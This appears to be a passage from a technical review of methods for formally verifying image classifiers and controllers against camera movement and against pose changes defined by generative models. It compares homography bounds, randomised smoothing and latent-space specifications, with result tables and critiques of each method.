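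$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}.$$

$K$ contains the focal length and the image centre, $R$ is the camera's rotation and $t$ is its movement. The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the surface, and $d$ is the camera's distance from it. Multiplying $H$ by $(u, v, 1)$ produces three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third accounts for perspective and gives the new position.

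For yaw, a turn of the camera to the left or right, the formula is short. With horizontal positions measured from the image centre and a focal length of $f$ pixels, the pixel at $u$ takes its value from

$$u_0 = f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + u\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - u\sin\psi}.$$

With $f = 100$ and a yaw of $\psi = 5°$, the centre pixel moves 8.7 pixels. A pixel 50 pixels to one side of the centre moves 11.4 pixels, and one 50 pixels to the other side moves 10.5. Shifting and stretching the image could match any two of these distances, but not all three.

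This formula holds when the camera only turns, even if the scene isn't flat. When the camera changes position, near objects move further across the image than distant ones, so the formula needs the flat-scene assumption. The method also ignores anything that comes between the camera and the surface, so a proof for a stop sign does not cover a camera movement that brings a lamp post in front of it.

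The rest of the 2024 algorithm carries over once there is a Lipschitz constant for the new curves. Their slope would become infinite if the divisor reached zero, but in the experiments this could only happen at yaw angles of 72 degrees or more. Durand and colleagues also built both bounds from two pieces each, processed pixels in parallel and adapted VENUS to make fuller use of the two-piece bounds. For a 5-degree rotation of the flat image, the average time to compute bounds for one CIFAR-10 image fell from 910 to 99 seconds. In April 2026 they corrected the code, which had left the slope of the bounding line out of the Lipschitz constant. A constant that is too small can stop the search early and leave a bound that cuts through the curve, so the guarantee also depends on details like this in the code. They do not report how much the correction changed the results.

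They tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust for the smallest MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and for one traffic-sign network.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilt sideways), up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilt up or down), up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
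| Forward, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Distances in metres mean little for images of handwritten digits, so the researchers chose focal lengths that made the angular changes similar across the datasets. Under their assumptions, the two movements with the highest shares, roll and sideways movement, are equivalent to a rotation and a shear of the image, respectively. Durand and colleagues point out that training sets often include such changes.

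They conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses to camera movement, but the shares of cases proved robust do not establish this alone. Of the 600 traffic-sign runs, 178 timed out, so those cases remain open. The others ended with a counterexample inside the enclosure, though the shear results show that such a counterexample may not be an image the transformation can produce. Running the network on the warped image at the counterexample's angle or distance would help separate real failures from artefacts, but the paper does not report this check.

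Larger movements loosen the bounds and also make the network's task harder. On MNIST, the proved share fell from 76% for yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues suggest input splitting, but that would multiply already long run times. Computing the bounds took 31 minutes on average for CIFAR-10, and verification took 89 minutes for traffic signs.

Another problem is that a turning camera brings scenery into view that the original photograph does not contain. The experiments fill this gap with black. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the proved share was 34% with black edges and 42% when a mirror image of the nearby content filled the gap. The traffic-sign results stayed the same with mirrored edges. Neither filling matches what a real camera would see, so the proofs give little assurance about new objects at the edge of the view.

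### The runway classifier

The most practical test used a small network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. Durand and colleagues trained it on images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, including randomly rotated and shifted copies, but did not train it for provable robustness. It classified about 91% of its test images correctly. They could prove it robust to camera shifts of 10 cm on only 16% of the images they examined, and to rotations of 1 degree on 1%.

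These figures are surprisingly low, since moving a camera by 10 cm hardly changes the view of a distant runway. The tolerance in the Lipschitz search may partly explain them. In the competition tests it was 0.01, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Moving each bound outwards by the tolerance can leave a gap of about 0.01 on each side of every curve, even if the camera barely moves. The enclosure then contains something close to an L-infinity ball with a radius of 2.5 grey levels. VENUS could not prove Boeing's runway network robust to noise a tenth as large. If the visibility test used the same tolerance, this added noise may have caused many of its failures.

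Results from DeepG suggest that the gap matters less for some networks. In a test with small rotations and scalings, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of images proved robust from 54.8% to 96.5%. Reducing it again to 0.001, with more samples, added only 1.3 points. But Balunović and colleagues trained most of their networks to resist pixel noise, and the runway classifier was not trained this way. Repeating its verification with a smaller tolerance would show how much of its apparent weakness is real.

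### Sampling and scene models

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it stays the most common for every alteration up to a certain size. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) extended this to rotation and translation in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. They had to bound an additional error, because rotating an image twice interpolates it twice and gives a slightly different result from a single rotation by the total angle.

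*TSS* (2020) estimates the winning margin from random samples, so its certificates hold with high confidence, but a few may be wrong. They also apply to the majority vote, which can require up to 10,000 runs of the network per image, according to Yang and colleagues. That is a lot of computation for a camera system that has to respond quickly.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies Lipschitz search directly to the network's output instead of bounding pixels. The tool treats the network as a black box and finds the worst combination of transformations for ResNet50, a large image classifier, in a few seconds on average. It searches only a few parameters, however large the network is. But testing a finite number of points proves nothing about the points in between without a valid limit on how fast the output can change,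 and that limit is much harder to obtain for a large network than for one pixel.

The main alternative for camera movement is a three-dimensional model of the scene. Durand and colleagues present their method as the first to formally verify perspective changes without one. An earlier workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, gave deterministic guarantees using a dense cloud of measured 3D points. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations*, combined scene projections with smoothing and certified about 80% accuracy using 30% of the projected frames. Point clouds can represent scenes that aren't flat, but someone has to measure them first, while a homography needs only the position of one surface.

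A single homography also moves everything in the image together. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own transformation, bound it with DeepG and combine the objects into one image. They carry these bounds through a neural controller and the physics of the system it controls, such as a cart balancing a pole, to get a set containing every state the system could reach. This worked for several time steps with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, though the bounds loosened at each step. The method requires a scene that divides into known objects and a model of how they move, so Estornell and colleagues consider it best suited to simulation.

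Where no such formula or scene model exists, Hanspal and Lomuscio learn the image changes from data. Durand and colleagues describe this approach as very efficient but object that it modifies the network.

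## Changes of pose and appearance learned by a generative model

A photograph of a face looking left does not show the far side of the head, so no formula can turn it into a photograph of the same face looking right. A generative model, however, can learn from many examples what such a change usually looks like. The models in this work are latent variable models, in which a decoder turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and an encoder does the reverse. Training arranges the space of codes, called the latent space, so that nearby codes produce similar images. A simple shape in this space, such as the line between the codes of two photographs, can then represent all the poses between those in the photographs.

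### A decoder in front of the network

One way to verify such a set is to treat the decoder as extra layers in front of the network, as with lighting and blur. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, did this for photographs of celebrities. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image and drew a straight line between the two codes. Then they checked whether a network that detects 40 attributes, such as baldness or a moustache, gives the same answers for every image the decoder produces from the codes on that line.

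Ordinary bound propagation fails here because it encloses the images in a convex set. Any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure of two heads. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the line itself through the layers. Each ReLU layer can bend the line into connected straight segments, adding a corner wherever a unit switches on or off. Tracking every segment gives exact results, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, so the program replaces runs of short segments with boxes.

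For one photograph, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same throughout the turn of the head. The method can also bound the share of a line on which an answer holds. When they gradually added a moustache to another face, the detector's "no beard" answer stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Proving results for a whole line was harder on large networks. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, the published version, Mirman, Hägele and colleagues' *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), achieved this for 23.8% of the queries on a network with 64,000 units.

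Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the same design to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two latent variables, and produces an 8 × 16 image of the runway. The combined generator and controller network has four inputs, while the controller alone has 128. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof assumes that the camera delivers only images that the generator can produce. In 2024, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous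 Time* still described this design as the state of the art for image-based controllers.

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out three faults in this approach. The chosen codes may not match the intended images, some may belong to images that show a different change, and some images of the right change may have codes outside the set.

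The verifier also tests the network on the decoder's reconstructions, which may be blurrier and less varied than photographs. If the decoder cannot generate glasses, the network will appear insensitive to them. Katz and colleagues had this problem when one of their generators produced only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes of the centre line. A proof using that generator would not have covered any image containing a dash. They detected the gap by computing how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make, and used a different generator.

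The last drawback is that verification takes a lot of computation. The verifier has to propagate the set through every layer of the decoder as well as the network, and decoders that generate good images are large.

### Starting from the middle of the network

Hanspal and Lomuscio cut the network under test into two parts. The feature layers $F$ turn an image into a list of features, and the task head $T$ turns the features into class scores, so $N(x) = T(F(x))$. They then attach an encoding head $H$, which turns the features into a code: $e(x) = H(F(x))$. Because $H$ is invertible, the features can be recovered exactly from the code. For a chosen set $Z$ of codes, the verifier has to establish that

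$$T(H^{-1}(z)) \text{ gives the right class for every } z \in Z.$$

If the code of an image $x$ lies in $Z$, then $H^{-1}$ maps the code back to $F(x)$, and the task head gives exactly the answer that the full network gives for $x$. A proof therefore covers every image whose code lies in $Z$, whether or not the decoder can generate it. The verifier analyses only $H^{-1}$ and $T$, so the decoder's size no longer affects how much computation a proof needs. The decoder is still needed to train the latent space and to turn counterexamples into images.

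Suppose, for example, that the network has two features and predicts class A over class B when the margin $f_1 - f_2$ is positive. Let the encoding head compute $z_1 = f_1 + f_2$ and $z_2 = f_2$. Inverting these equations gives $f_1 = z_1 - z_2$ and $f_2 = z_2$, so the margin in terms of the code is $z_1 - 2z_2$. An image with features $(3, 1)$ has the code $(4, 1)$ and a margin of 2.

Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of set around such a code. A Region is an L-infinity ball in latent space, so each number in the code may change by up to $\varepsilon$. In the example, the smallest margin in a Region is $2 - 3\varepsilon$. A Region of radius 0.4 is therefore robust, because its margin is at least 0.8. If the radius is 0.8, the Region includes the code $(3.2, 1.8)$, where the margin is −0.4 and the network predicts class B.

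An Axis set varies only the coordinates that training has tied to a known change. For example, one coordinate might run from 0 for no beard to 1 for a full beard. If $z_1$ were such a coordinate, an Axis set of radius 0.8 would keep $z_2$ at 1, and the margin would never fall below 1.2. The network would be provably robust on this set even though it fails on the Region of the same radius.

A Segment joins the codes of two images, such as a photograph and its mirror image. Hanspal and Lomuscio describe it as a path, but their printed formula has a separate mixing weight for each coordinate:

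$$Z = e(x_1) + \alpha\,\big(e(x_2) - e(x_1)\big), \qquad \alpha \in [0,1]^{\text{latent dim}}.$$

This is a box with the two codes at opposite corners. A line would need a single $\alpha$ shared by all coordinates. A network can be robust along the line but not throughout the box. If the second image in the example has the code $(6, 2.5)$, the margin falls steadily from 2 to 1 along the line, so the network is robust there. But the box also contains $(4, 2.5)$, where the margin is −1. If the experiments used the printed formula, their proofs also cover the line, but some of their counterexamples may lie off it.

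### What the verifier proved

The main comparison used a small network that classifies CelebA photographs of celebrities by gender. For each design, Hanspal and Lomuscio ran VeriNet on 100 queries to check whether the network's answer stays the same as a head turns from one pose to the mirrored one. The last column gives the FID score of the decoder's images. A lower score means the images are statistically closer to real photographs.

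| Design | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder first | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 | 219 |
| Deeper decoder first | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 | 107 |
| ResNet18 decoder first | 0 | 42 | 58 | – | 90 |
| Encoding head, latent size 32 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 114 |
| Encoding head, latent size 64 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 112 |
| Encoding head, latent size 192 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 | 105 |
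| Encoding head, latent size 392 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 | 102 |

Verification was harder when the decoder in front of the network generated better images. The verifier left 58 queries undecided and produced no proofs for the decoder with the most realistic images, while the decoder that was quickest to verify had by far the worst images. For the new design, the verifier decided every query within seconds.

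The new method is faster, but its higher number of proofs does not show that it is more precise, because the two designs verify different sets. One set contains images generated by a separate decoder, and the other contains the network's own feature vectors. The 39 refutations with the small decoder may be real failures on poor images, and the new sets may be easier for the network to pass.

The shortest version also has the advantage that only one layer of 64 non-linear units lies between its codes and the network's answer. Without those units, the margin would change at a constant rate along a line, so every point between two correctly classified ends would also be classified correctly. The 99 proofs are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they first appear. Larger latent spaces mean cutting the network earlier and verifying more of its layers, and they produced more refutations.

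Image size hardly matters because the verifier skips the feature layers. On a larger gender classifier, with 128 × 128 images and 72,000 ReLU units, the verifier proved 95 or 96 of 100 queries with the new design, taking 0.4 to 1.9 seconds each. With the small decoder in front, VeriNet proved 59, taking 33 seconds each.

Hanspal and Lomuscio also tested ResNet18 classifiers on traffic signs and on computer-rendered objects, such as chairs and tables seen from different angles and distances. In each test they proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries, taking 1.9 to 4.7 seconds per proof. The method is well suited to the rendered objects, since turning a chair reveals surfaces that a homography cannot show. But in these tests the verifier analysed only two layers of non-linear units and left out most of ResNet18.

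Axis sets also did well. For many images, coordinates with a trained meaning were provably safe over almost their whole range, while the others were safe only for much smaller changes. Regions did badly. With a latent size of 32, the largest radius VeriNet could prove was 0.01, and only for fewer than 10% of the queries. The paper's illustrations of Regions use much larger radii, 0.1 and 0.3. A Region has the same weakness as a ball of pixel noise, because every coordinate can move in the worst direction at once. Some coordinates without a trained meaning also change the object's class, so the network should then change its answer.

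A counterexample in this design is a code, which the decoder must turn into an image before anyone can inspect it. Since the decoder only approximately reverses the encoder, the network may classify the decoded image correctly. On CelebA, only 34% of the decoded counterexamples fooled the full network, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. When a decoded image did not fool the network, Hanspal and Lomuscio searched near its code for one that did. This raised the shares to 100% for CelebA, 92% for traffic signs and 96% for Fashion-MNIST. On CelebA the search typically took about three steps, compared with 174 for a search that did not start from the verifier's counterexample. The verifier is therefore useful for finding failures, but an unconfirmed counterexample may be a code that no real image produces.

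### Whether real images fall inside the set

The guarantee covers every image whose code lies in $Z$, but there is no proof that the code of a real photograph of a turned head lies there. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that their design does not solve this problem, and they measure its size. For Segments, they encoded images taken at intermediate stages of a change and computed how far each code was from the path between the two ends, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. Most distances were low compared with those in an untrained latent space. Adding a training term that pushed the encoder and decoder towards being exact inverses reduced the distances further.

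However, a line has no width, so a code that is only close to it is outside the set. Including such codes would require thickening the set by at least the measured distance. The lowest value marked on the published histogram is 0.3, which is 30 times the largest Region radius that VeriNet could prove. The histogram is too coarse to show that real intermediate images fall within a distance the verifier could handle. If the experiments used the box in the printed formula, the set may contain more real images, but the paper measures distance only to the path.

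For Axis sets, the authors checked whether each trained coordinate responds only to its own change. They divided the strongest response from a wrong coordinate by the response from the right one. Without special training this ratio was close to 1, so the coordinates did not separate the changes. Training made the ratio low, but in larger latent spaces it was harder to separate the changes and keep good reconstructions.

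Hanspal and Lomuscio themselves raise a deeper objection, that the network under test helps to define its own test because its feature layers help to compute the codes. They reply that the feature layers and the encoding head can be regarded together as one encoder, and the inverse head as a less computationally demanding replacement for a decoder followed by the feature layers. Seen this way, the design has the same structure as the earlier one. They add that if the feature layers give two images identical features, the network must give both the same answer, so nothing is lost when many images share a code.

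The reply works for images to which the feature layers give similar features, but not for an image whose features they get badly wrong. Suppose that in the small example a slightly rotated copy of the image has features $(1, 2)$. Its code is $(3, 2)$ and its margin is −1, so the network misclassifies it. The same error in the features puts the code outside the Region of radius 0.4 around $(4, 1)$, so the proof for that Region remains valid but does not cover the rotated image. With a decoder in front, the verifier would run the rotated image through the feature layers and find the error, provided that the decoder could generate the image.

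Durand and colleagues object that the method modifies the network. How much it does so depends on where the network is cut. Hanspal and Lomuscio can sometimes leave the original network frozen and train only the added parts. But the last layers of a classifier may have discarded the pose information that a decoder needs, and the original network may then have to be trained along with the added parts. If so, the proof applies to the retrained network rather than the original.

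Durand and colleagues also object that the method does not use exact formulas where they exist. This applies to the traffic-sign test, because there are exact formulas for rotating, scaling and tilting a flat sign. The objection is weak for faces or chairs, and Hanspal and Lomuscio recommend their method mainly for changes that are hard to define mathematically.

### Other ways to learn a specification

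One way to avoid having a network define its own test is to use a second network to define it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this second network a specification network. For example, the driving network must brake whenever a separate stop-sign detector finds a sign in the image. They advise training the detector on different data, and preferably giving it a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share errors. The test still leaves out any signs the detector misses. The experiments were very small, with traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels and no more than 35 units in any hidden layer.

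Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to define the condition to be verified. For example, a user can require that whenever a classifier labels an image "truck", the image matches "wheels" better than "ears". Like Hanspal and Lomuscio, they split the classifier into an encoder and a head and run the check on its internal features, which keeps the problem small. CLIP learned its concepts independently of the classifier, but the check depends on a linear map fitted between the two models' features, so the result is only as reliable as that map.

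In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) address the mismatch between codes and images with a model that is invertible all the way from pixels to codes. They design it so that a ball around the centre of the latent space contains exactly the most typical images, up to a chosen share of the model's probability. A user could verify a digit classifier on the most typical 90% of digits, for instance, though the percentage refers to the distribution the model learned, which may differ from what people actually write. When the researchers searched for digits that a classifier recognises with low confidence, an ordinary verifier returned noise, while the search restricted by their model returned images from the learned distribution. Because the model is fully invertible, a code has as many numbers as the image has pixels, so the verifier loses the small input that makes the other designs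 fast.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the generative model but sets conditions on its latent space. Each change must have its own direction, independent of the others, and moving along that direction must change the image continuously. These conditions resemble what Hanspal and Lomuscio measure for Axis sets.

Researchers have also continued to place a generator in front of the network being verified. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) verifies a classifier on all the images that a generator produces from one original and a ball of codes. The 2024 verification competition included a benchmark of this kind, with a generator that had learned to shear handwritten digits, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In 2025, *Scalable and Interpretable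 Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* used learned latent spaces to check driving networks under changes of brightness and motion blur. Shear, brightness and simple blur can all be described by formulas, so these tests are convenient for comparing tools but do not need a learned model.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, suggests a practical check on learned sets. When verification fails, an engineer can judge from the counterexample whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator drew a bad image. A bad image shows where the generator needs more training data. A successful proof produces no counterexample, so an engineer is less likely to notice if the generator left out part of the intended change.
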